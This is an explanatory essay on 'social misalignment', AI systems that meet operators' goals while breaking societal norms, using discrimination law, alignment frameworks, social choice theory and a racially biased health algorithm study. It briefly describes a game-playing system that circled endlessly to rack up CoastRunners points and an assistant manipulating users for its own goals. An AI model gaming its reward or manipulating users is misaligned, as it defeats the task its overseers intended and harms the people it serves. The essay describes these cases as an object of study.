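# Social misalignment: AI systems that meet their objectives but break society's norms

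## Basic terms of AI alignment and discrimination law

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to. Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which employers, lenders, landlords and others may treat people differently. Both apply when a company uses software to make decisions about people, such as which applicants get a loan or an interview. The software can do exactly what the company wants and still break a rule that society expects the company to follow, which is called social misalignment.

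### A lending case

Earnest Operations is an American company that lends to students and refinances their debts. When it began scoring refinancing applicants by algorithm, it used a scorecard. Staff chose the inputs and weights they thought would predict default, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. One input was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate at which loans associated with a college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores if other borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates.

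The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, that the college input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest had dropped the input from its refinancing model in September 2017. It denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

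The settlement does not establish that the scorecard predicted default well or made money. If it did both, it was aligned with Earnest. But it was not aligned with an applicant who would have repaid in full and paid a higher rate because of her college's record, or with the state, which expects lenders not to put racial groups at a disadvantage in this way. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on whom we mean. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes "direct" alignment, with whoever operates the system, from "social" alignment, with everyone it affects.

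### How a system gets its objective

Earnest's staff set the scorecard's weights by hand. Most predictors now learn their weights from records of past cases, and for that a developer has to write down an objective function, a formula that turns the system's performance into a single number for training to push up or down. Take a lender with records of n past loans. For loan i, let yᵢ be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, and let pᵢ be the probability of default that the model assigns. A common objective is the average log loss:

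L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Training adjusts the weights to make L small. Confident mistakes increase L the most. For example, a loan that was repaid adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum if the model had put the risk of default at 10%, but −log 0.1, or about 2.30, if the model had put it at 90%.

The operator adds a rule to turn a prediction into a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default loses it $9,000. The expected profit on an applicant with default risk p is 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. A lender that wants to maximize profit therefore approves applicants whose risk is below 10% and rejects those whose risk is above it. Here, profit per loan is the narrow objective, the measurable goal that the operator builds the system to achieve. Neither the formula nor the rule accounts for what happens to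 the people the lender rejects.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their objectives in stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. People then pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers also write down principles, such as that the model should not help with a crime, and have a model grade answers against them. Those grades can supplement the human comparisons or replace some of them.

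All of these objectives are substitutes for something harder to measure. The lender cares about future borrowers, but the formula is based only on past ones. The developer of a chatbot wants true and useful answers, but the reward model is based only on the choices of raters who may have been in a hurry, or who liked an answer because it sounded right. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, attribute much of this to the time and attention needed to evaluate behaviour properly. Designers fall back on simpler proxies, such as judging a cleaning robot only by the dirt they can see. They also describe a system that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The score was a reasonable proxy for racing well until the system optimised it hard. The boat went round in circles indefinitely, crashing into obstacles and collecting points,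 and never finished the race.

Earnest is a more serious example. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the decisions it had made on refinancing. A model with that target does well whenever it agrees with the old decisions, regardless of whether the borrowers repaid.

Another difficulty arises before anyone writes a formula, because people often do not know exactly what they want or cannot put it into words. Korinek and Balwit treat working out the goal as a separate task from conveying it to the machine.

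### Aligned with what

Even when a system serves one person, "what she wants" can mean several things. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences (revealed or informed), interests and values as possible targets, and Korinek and Balwit repeat his list. These targets can differ widely, as when a bank manager asks a system for fewer defaults.

A system aligned with her instructions does what she literally told it to do. It could comply by rejecting every applicant, because a bank that makes no loans has no defaults. A system aligned with her intentions does what she meant, which was presumably to cut defaults while lending about as much as before.

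Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows. A system that learned from her past decisions would pick up her good judgement along with any habit of favouring people from her own town, even one she would disown if someone pointed it out. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she reasoned well and had all the relevant facts.

A person's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. An AI system that targets her interests might keep her out of a lending boom she is eager to join.

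Values concern what the system morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society. Here the loan applicants can matter for their own sake, whereas under the earlier headings they matter only to the extent that the manager cares about them or that treating them badly would hurt her. Gabriel's list distinguishes the things a system could be aligned with, but largely leaves open whose instructions, preferences or values these are. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that alignment research has mostly dealt with a single human operator, and that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

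The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses such a one-operator definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where a system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns motives, not competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes H likes them still counts as aligned. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. He separates getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, and he considers many of the problems a broader definition would include much less urgent.

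In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called the property "intent alignment". He first described an AI that does what "you" want, but within a few sentences he was describing what "we" want, and his example of a bad outcome was a system at cross purposes with humanity. The change from "you" to "we" is harmless as long as everyone wants the same thing, but a lender and the applicants it rejects want different things.

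### The parties

The operator is the person or organisation that builds or runs an AI system and sets its goal. Korinek and Balwit use the term similarly, and acknowledge that different entities may in practice build and run the system. Where that distinction matters, the developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use. When a hospital buys a program from a software firm to screen job applicants, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

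The user is whoever interacts with the system directly, by typing to a chatbot or reading a score. At Earnest, the users included the company's underwriters, who until 2018 could override the model on approval and price.

An affected party is anyone other than the operator who is affected by the system's decisions. This can include users, such as someone who asks a company's chatbot for medical advice. Earnest's applicants were affected parties who had no access to the model, and the state alleged that some of the company's rejection notices listed the wrong reasons.

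Society is the wider group whose rules apply to all of these people. It may be a city, a country or all of humanity, depending on the question.

### Norms and discrimination

A societal norm is a rule of conduct, legal or informal, that members of a society expect each other to follow. Waiting one's turn in a queue is an informal norm, and stopping at a red light is a legal one. The state backs legal norms with penalties, while communities enforce informal norms themselves, for example when customers, employees or shareholders press a company to give up a practice they find unethical.

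A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids people to base certain decisions on. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* covers nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. The list does not include income or where a person studied, so an employer in Britain may prefer graduates of one university to those of another, provided the preference does not indirectly discriminate on one of the nine grounds.

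Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. An employer who rejects a qualified woman because he wants a man for the job discriminates directly. With few exceptions, the employer cannot defend this with a good business reason. One exception is age, where the *Equality Act 2010* permits less favourable treatment if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

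Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that applies to everyone. The rule is discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage, and if the party applying it cannot show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An employer who requires all applicants to be at least 180 centimetres tall turns away far more women than men, and acts lawfully only if the job justifies the requirement. Acas, the British workplace advice service, points out that indirect discrimination can be unintentional.

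The complaint about Earnest's college input is of this second kind. Every refinancing applicant faced the same scorecard, the disputed input was not race, and the alleged harm was the difference in results between racial groups. A White graduate of a college with a high default rate would also have lost points. Since January 2024, British law has allowed people without the protected characteristic to bring a claim too, if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it.

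American lawyers use the terms disparate treatment and disparate impact, which correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, describes a new rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since July 21, 2026, the regulations have stated that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact, whereas the earlier text indicated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

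Both sides have gone to court. On October 29, two civil rights and community groups sued over the Bureau's rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious decisions, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

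In its case against Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that each use of the college input violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore also the state's consumer protection law. A similar claim would now have to overcome a federal rule under which such use does not violate the Act.

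## What makes an AI system socially misaligned

Any effect Earnest's scorecard had on Black and Hispanic applicants in 2017 would be the same today, but the federal rule on credit discrimination has changed. If "socially misaligned" meant "illegal", a regulator could make a system aligned by rewriting a regulation. Law is still a serious candidate for the standard, and Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, advocates a "law-first approach" to alignment as a whole. The other main candidates are the welfare of the people a system affects and the preferences those people share. Korinek and Balwit draw on all three standards at different points, though the standards conflict in some cases.

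### Direct and social alignment

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, an AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, "irrespective of whether it imposes externalities on other parties". A program that writes convincing phishing emails for a fraudster can be directly aligned. A system is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

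An externality is an effect on other people that they did not agree to and that the beneficiary does not compensate them for. Korinek and Balwit's examples include spying on people, tricking consumers into buying things, and unfairly discriminating against job or loan applicants. They also count effects that reach people through prices, which economists call pecuniary externalities. For example, if AI systems replace many workers, wages can fall for the workers they haven't replaced. Externalities can also be good. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer.

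A socially aligned system can still have externalities. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, while many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful for any benefit to justify. The system should strike the balance between benefits and harms that society would choose, so someone has to work out what that balance is.

### The ideal benchmark

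Korinek and Balwit start with an idealised case in which society has complete preferences and itself builds, runs and fully controls the system. Complete preferences means that, for any two options open to the system, society either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In this case, society is the operator, and social alignment is the same problem as direct alignment.

A perfectly altruistic private operator could achieve the same result, but only as long as she was right about what society wants. If she was wrong, or society changed its mind, she would be imposing her own view on everyone else. Korinek and Balwit call such a person a dictator and consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct her.

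Economists often express complete preferences as a social welfare function, which gives each option a score. Let uᵢ(x) be the welfare of person i under option x. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

A Rawlsian function, after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at whoever is worst off:

W(x) = min { u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x) }

Suppose a bank can either let its system reject applicants with no appeal or pay staff to review each rejection. The numbers below are invented welfare scores for three people.

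| Option | Bank's owner | Approved borrower | Rejected applicant | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Staff review | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 5 |

The utilitarian function favours having no appeal, because 21 is more than 19. The Rawlsian function favours staff review, because 5 is more than 2. The disagreement is about how much the gains of well-off people should count, so more data about the bank would not settle it. A developer who builds either function into a system takes a position on that question.

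Developers may find welfare functions appealing because training already consists of pushing a number up or down. Korinek and Balwit warn that imposing a bad welfare function does harm even when the intentions are good. One common version treats a person's welfare as proportional to what she consumes. The utilitarian sum is then total consumption, so a dollar counts the same whether it goes to the owner or the rejected applicant.

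### Why society has no complete ranking

Voting might seem to be a way to find out what society prefers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority votes can fail to produce a consistent ranking, even when every voter has one. Suppose a city can afford one new AI system, and three residents rank its possible uses:

- Ana: traffic lights, then bus timetables, then parking fines.
- Ben: bus timetables, then parking fines, then traffic lights.
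- Carla: parking fines, then traffic lights, then bus timetables.

Ana and Carla prefer traffic lights to buses. Ana and Ben prefer buses to parking fines. Ben and Carla prefer parking fines to traffic lights. Whichever use the city picks, two of the three residents would rather have a different one.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent social ranking. He required a rule to work for every combination of individual rankings, to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all of these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always become society's.

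Welfare functions avoid Arrow's result because they use more information than rankings. The bank example assumed that the owner's 10 and the rejected applicant's 2 were on the same scale, which lets us add up or compare their welfare. But there is no agreed way to measure welfare on such a scale. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat ideal social alignment as a benchmark that real systems cannot reach.

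### Misalignment as a breach of what people agree on

Society broadly agrees on how to rank some pairs of options but not others. Korinek and Balwit call these shared rankings a partial ordering. A system is socially aligned if its choices correspond to this ordering. It is socially misaligned if its choices contradict it, that is, "if society generally agrees that it would make different choices".

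Suppose a lender's system can follow one of three policies:

- A: it sets interest rates by predicted risk alone.
- B: it does the same, but sets aside some loans for people with no credit history and charges everyone else slightly more to cover the cost.
- C: it charges Black applicants more than White applicants with the same predicted risk.

Nearly everyone would rank both A and B above C, but people would be divided over A and B. A system that follows C is therefore socially misaligned, however much money C makes. A system that follows A or B contradicts nothing people agree on, although many will dislike its choice.

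Whether a system is socially misaligned also depends on which options are available to it. In Korinek and Balwit's example, society ranks A above both B and C but cannot rank B against C. A system that picks B is misaligned if it could have picked A. If A is impossible, choosing either B or C is consistent with society's ranking.

Korinek and Balwit accept "near-universal agreement" rather than unanimity, and give saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities as examples. But lowering the standard can bring back Condorcet's problem. With three options, a cycle is impossible if each ranking needs the support of more than two-thirds of people. Suppose more than two-thirds put A above B, more than two-thirds put B above C, and more than two-thirds put C above A. Fewer than a third would reject each ranking, so at least one person would have to accept all three, which nobody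 with consistent preferences can do. With m options, the same argument requires support above (m − 1)/m, or 95% when there are 20 options. A chatbot chooses among far more than 20 possible answers, so ruling out cycles this way would require almost everyone to agree.

Larger groups also tend to agree on less. The members of a club may share many expectations that their country does not, so a system can comply with the country's norms while breaking those of the club that runs it. Humanity as a whole agrees on even less, but Korinek and Balwit suggest that almost everyone accepts that humans should be involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons.

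Rights are one way to record partial agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights guarantees certain entitlements without ranking every possible law or budget. When society leaves options unranked, people sometimes agree that operators should be free to choose among them, as with a company's product design. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit consider settling such conflicts a basic task of governance.

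On this account, social misalignment has two sources. The first is an operator who uses AI to break an existing norm. Most norms that apply to AI are much older than AI and apply to whoever uses it. For example, a civilian may not kill someone, and so may not program a robot to do it. The second is a new capability for which no norm exists. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments kept it for valuable targets such as suspected serious criminals, so a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. AI now makes mass surveillance possible with far less labour.

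The second source fits poorly with the formal criterion. The first government to use AI for mass surveillance may break no rule. If its citizens already agree that they would not choose such surveillance, the system contradicts their preferences and is misaligned. But if they have never thought about it, they have no agreed ranking for the system to contradict. The broader definition, which counts the welfare of everyone affected, can still identify a problem in that case, so it is not interchangeable with the formal criterion.

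Such shifts between standards are common. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways, from the main archive of language processing research. Annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled the behaviour each paper aimed for. The most common label was "underspecified". Some of those papers may have been clearer in the main text, but in the part of the collection that was read more closely, researchers also often left their normative basis unstated. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish norms from values, which are broad priorities such as equality. They also distinguish norms from moral judgements, such as that lying is wrong, which have more force than many everyday norms.

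### Four parties instead of two

Korinek and Balwit's main contrast is between an operator and society. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, use four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who wrote the chapter on alignment, consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. They list six ways this can happen:

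| Favoured party | Party that loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | The manipulation spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people |
| Developer | User | The developer's goals lead the assistant to manipulate the user |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while undermining valuable institutions |
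| Society | User | The assistant unduly limits the user's freedom for national security |

Gabriel and Keeling do not count favouring the user over the developer as misalignment. Strong privacy protections, for example, might deprive a developer of valuable data and even make a product unprofitable without making it misaligned. They add two cases of misalignment in which a system harms the user or society and nobody benefits, and call such a system misaligned "simpliciter", meaning without qualification.

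Discrimination can fall under more than one of these headings. A lender that builds and profits from a discriminatory model gains at society's expense. A hospital whose biased screening program turns away good nurses harms the nurses and itself. Korinek and Balwit's definition counts both as failures of social alignment. The four-party account also shows who gains, which matters to anyone trying to change the operator's incentives.

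The four-party account can also classify a system as misaligned for favouring society too much. Suppose an assistant reports every user's political conversations to the police, and most citizens approve. Gabriel and Keeling could object that it disproportionately favours society over the user. Korinek and Balwit could object only if society's agreed ranking protected the user, perhaps through a right to privacy.

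Whether a system is socially misaligned then depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues want the answer to come from principles that people endorse after a fair process of deliberation, not simply from developers weighing one party's gains against another's losses. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk that develops this view, Gabriel (2025) argued that two popular alignment targets, human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties.

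### Undesirable trends

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes three ideals. Task Reliability requires a system to do what its developers or users want. Takeover Avoidance concerns powerful future systems that might escape human control. Social Judiciousness, the ideal closest to social alignment, requires that a system's outputs, in the setting where people use it, do not "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends". A recommender that gets more clicks by making people addicted or polarised can succeed at Task Reliability but fail at Social Judiciousness.

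Task Reliability and Social Judiciousness also differ in what has to be aligned. A test of Task Reliability can measure the model by itself, but a judgement of Social Judiciousness also covers the people and institutions that use it. The same model may therefore be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another.

Jha and colleagues identify two sources of failure. Training Data Conservatism is undesirable behaviour caused by biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data. Malicious Use is when powerful or malicious actors use AI for their own ends. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Better training data may help a facial recognition program that makes more mistakes on darker-skinned people, but greater accuracy could make matters worse if a police force uses the program to target them.

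Earnest does not fit easily into either category. Staff chose the college input by hand, so the problem did not come from training data, and the state's case did not depend on malice. Counting a lender as a "powerful" actor pursuing its chosen ends would bring a great deal of ordinary business under Malicious Use. The definition also does not specify which trends are undesirable. Jha and colleagues say the target is "some external normative standard", which someone still has to supply.

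### Aligned for whom

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Here the agent is the AI system, and the principal may be its user, the company behind it or someone it affects. Misalignment can arise along three axes.

The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formula reflects the real goal. Predictive policing software is meant to help reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which are a better measure of where police have been active than of crime. The software sends more police to areas they already patrol heavily, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the prediction. The information axis concerns whether people can observe, understand and verify what a system does. A developer might specify a goal perfectly and still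 be unable to check whether the system is pursuing it.

The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix contrasts "shareholders", a broad group that includes developers, companies, regulators and users, with "stakeholders", whom the system affects. A transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. This is very close to pure social misalignment, in which the operator gets exactly what it wants.

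LaCroix concludes that alignment is always partial and relative to some principal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines misalignment as a tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. LaCroix goes further and considers complete alignment for everyone incoherent when a system is sufficiently complex. The useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

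LaCroix disputes the hope that a fair process could settle what counts as aligned. People may agree on a procedure and still end up with a poor formula or a system they cannot inspect, and those with more power and expertise will influence the procedure. These objections show that a fair process is not enough to produce an aligned system, but it may still be the right way to choose a standard. LaCroix accepts that it can reduce conflict on the principals axis.

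### A lawful system that ruins a competitor

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan its routes. Its costs fall, it cuts its prices, and customers leave an older rival, which goes bankrupt. The company has broken no law and deceived nobody, but the externality is still large because the rival's owners and workers did not agree to their losses and receive no compensation.

Korinek and Balwit discuss this kind of competition. The system serves the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, so it is aligned at the level of the company. It is also aligned at the level of society, because society's norms allow firms to take customers from each other as long as they obey the law and consumers benefit.

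Someone who judges misalignment by welfare can try to reach the same verdict by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Much of what the rival loses goes to the company and its customers, so the total may rise, but it can also fall. If the company gains $1 million, its customers gain $200,000, and the rival's owners and workers lose $1.5 million, the total falls by $300,000. Few people would call the routing system socially misaligned for that reason.

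The defender of welfare can answer that society is better off allowing competition in general, even though some instances do more harm than good. That may well explain why the norm exists, but it means that we judge the routing system by the norm rather than by adding up its effects.

Most people might prefer the rival to survive and still think that companies should be free to compete. The routing system therefore counts as aligned only if the partial ordering ranks what operators may do as well as outcomes.

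The other accounts are less definite. Gabriel and colleagues discuss John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act freely unless they harm others, and they take harm to include setbacks to "important interests in which they have rights". A delivery company has an interest in keeping its customers but no right to them, which suggests that the routing system does nothing wrong. But in the same chapter, they say that limits may be needed when someone uses an assistant to outcompete people who don't have one. For Jha and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the bankruptcy contributes to a trend such as growing monopoly, and whether that trend is undesirable. On LaCroix's principals axis, the system is aligned with the company that uses it and misaligned with the rival.

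### A discriminatory decision that costs little

In the opposite case, the loss is small but the breach is clear. A real example that doesn't involve AI is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow worked in the police department's Intelligence Division. A new commander wanted to replace her with a man, and in 2017 the department moved her to a uniformed job elsewhere. She kept her rank and pay but lost her unmarked take-home car and had to work some weekends. She sued for sex discrimination.

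The lower courts ruled against Muldrow because she had not shown a "materially significant disadvantage". The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to a term or condition of her employment, but "that harm need not be significant". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Muldrow had proved discrimination.

The Court contrasted this with the rule against retaliation, which bars an employer from punishing someone for complaining of discrimination. That rule applies only if the punishment is serious enough to deter a reasonable worker from complaining. So the size of the harm helps decide whether there is a breach in one part of the statute but not in another.

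Suppose a landlord's AI system rejects a woman because of her race, and she rents an identical flat next door the same afternoon. She has lost an hour and a bus fare, a tiny financial loss compared with the bankrupt delivery company's. But only the landlord's system contradicts something on which society broadly agrees. LaCroix's principals axis cannot separate it from the routing system, because each serves its operator at someone else's expense, so we need a norm to tell them apart.

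The woman's loss is larger than it looks, because discrimination can be humiliating and many small refusals can add up to exclusion from a whole neighbourhood. These harms help to explain why the norm exists. But if the landlord paid each person it rejected on racial grounds enough to make up for both the insult and the inconvenience, the payment would remove the externality under Korinek and Balwit's definition, and the landlord would still be discriminating. We therefore need norms to classify these two cases, while externalities help to explain why we have the norms and where we may need new ones.

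Breaking a norm is not enough to make a system misaligned. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on how language models justify their choices, treats breaking a norm and causing harm as independent. A system that reports fraud may do good even though it breaks a norm of loyalty, and a rigidly honest system may do harm by revealing private information. The paper reserves "misalignment" for behaviour that breaks a norm, causes harm and comes with a self-interested justification. The last condition suits its experiments on models' stated reasons but would exclude most scorecards, which come with no stated reasons. Korinek and Balwit's criterion handles the fraud case more simply. If people broadly agree that reporting fraud matters more than loyalty, a system that reports it has made the choice society would make.

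### Can a welfare sum include a right?

A utilitarian might still try to avoid separate norms by counting discrimination as a loss in total welfare. Suppose 50 prejudiced neighbours would each gain 1 unit of welfare if the landlord rejected the woman, and she would lose 10. Rejecting her would raise total welfare by 40. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that the usual welfare functions may miss considerations such as discrimination, and mention that these could be given a negative weight. With a penalty of 100 for discriminating, rejecting her would lower total welfare by 60, so the system accepts her.

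They point out that the weight is hard to choose. With 200 prejudiced neighbours, the total is 200 − 10 − 100, or +90, and the system rejects her again. A larger penalty only raises the number of prejudiced neighbours needed for a rejection. We could refuse to count the pleasure people take in discrimination, but then we would be using something other than welfare to decide whose gains matter. Even without the neighbours, a large enough profit for the landlord would have the same effect.

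Another possibility is to give the right absolute priority. Let V be the number of times an option violates the right, and let W be total welfare, measured so that it is never negative. Then score each option as

S = W/(1 + W) − V

The first term is always below 1, so an option with fewer violations always gets a higher score. An option with no violations and a welfare of only 5 scores about 0.83, while one with a single violation and a welfare of a million scores just below zero. Korinek and Balwit note that some priority rankings cannot be expressed as a utility function. This one can, because violations come in whole numbers. But the formula is no longer a sum of people's welfare. It ranks options first by how many times they violate the right, and uses welfare only to break ties.

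Even this formula does not match how most people understand the right. Under the formula, a landlord should discriminate against one applicant if doing so somehow stopped two other landlords from discriminating. A right against discrimination normally forbids each landlord to discriminate, whatever other landlords do. Relatedly, Gabriel and colleagues observe that when people's interests conflict, we often ask what rights they have instead of weighing their claims.

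Absolute priority would also be too strict where a rule's legality under discrimination law depends on whether it is proportionate, as it does in Britain for age limits and neutral rules. Judging proportionality involves comparing what the rule achieves with the harm it does. The norm itself therefore makes effects on welfare relevant in these cases.

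## How social misalignment differs from technical misalignment

A landlord whose system rejects tenants because of their race may want it to do so, while other operators are horrified to discover that their systems discriminate. The applicants suffer the same wrong in both cases. A better system would solve the problem for the horrified operators, but the landlord wouldn't use it unless he had a reason to stop discriminating.

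### Four combinations

Technical misalignment is a failure of direct alignment, in which the system does not do what its operator wants. A system can fail its operator, break society's norms, do both, or do neither.

| | Respects society's norms | Breaks society's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Serves its operator | A routing system helps a delivery company win customers from a rival | A landlord's system rejects tenants because of their race |
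| Fails its operator | A phone assistant calls the wrong person | A résumé screener discriminates, although its designer wanted no bias |

The phone assistant example comes from Korinek and Balwit. Tim is about to go out at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The assistant calls and wakes his boss instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". Tim is embarrassed, but a mistaken late call is only a breach of good manners.

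Pure social misalignment belongs in the top right of the table. To outsiders, it can look the same as the case below it, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. We can tell the two apart by asking whether a fully informed operator would want the behaviour changed. If so, the system is technically misaligned, whatever else is wrong with it. If not, and the system breaks a norm, the misalignment is purely social.

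Of the targets Gabriel lists, this question concerns the operator's informed preferences, so a system can follow her instructions exactly and still be technically misaligned. "Fully informed" must mean that she knows the facts, not that her moral judgement improves. If we imagined every operator with perfect moral judgement, none would want to discriminate, and pure social misalignment would be impossible by definition.

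A landlord who has no objection to discrimination may still want his discriminatory AI system changed if he faces a large fine. To find out whether his goals conflict with society's, we should ask what he would want if nobody could punish him, though we still need to consider the fine when predicting what he will do.

### The screener and the recommender

In Korinek and Balwit's example, Ted designs a résumé screener and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. But the data reflect existing bias, and the system learns to reproduce it through names, addresses and places of education, which correlate with race. Ted would want this changed if he knew about it, so the screener is technically misaligned. It also breaks a norm, since society broadly agrees that employers should not favour one race.

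Suppose another designer builds an identical screener, leaves out race only to look neutral, and is content with the results. This screener has the same code and produces the same rejections, but it is directly aligned.

Korinek and Balwit make the same comparison with a recommendation model that Mark builds to maximise engagement on a social network. In one version, Mark is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. They treat this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the other version, he finds out about a stark increase in polarisation and does not change course, which they call a failure of social alignment. (They base this on the size of the externality. By their formal criterion, people would also have to agree broadly that they would rather have a less polarising system.)

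The diagnosis depends on what Mark wants, and the best evidence of that is what he does after finding out. If he says he is dismayed but the model is still running unchanged a year later, we have good reason to doubt him.

People often divide the harms of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone sets out to do harm with a system, like a fraudster who uses it to write phishing emails. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as with Ted's screener. The indifferent Mark fits neither category, because he isn't trying to polarise anyone, but once he knows what his model does, he can't call it an accident. Misuse can also serve the user while failing the operator, as when the fraudster uses a chatbot whose developer forbids fraud.

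### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Ted and Mark are fictional, so we can stipulate what they want, but we have to infer what a real operator wants. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for special care programmes. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive.

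The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

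This happened because the developer had trained the software to predict a patient's total medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to possible discrimination and mistrust in the health system. Lower spending therefore made sick Black patients look healthier than they were.

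To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data and varied only what the models predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
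|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

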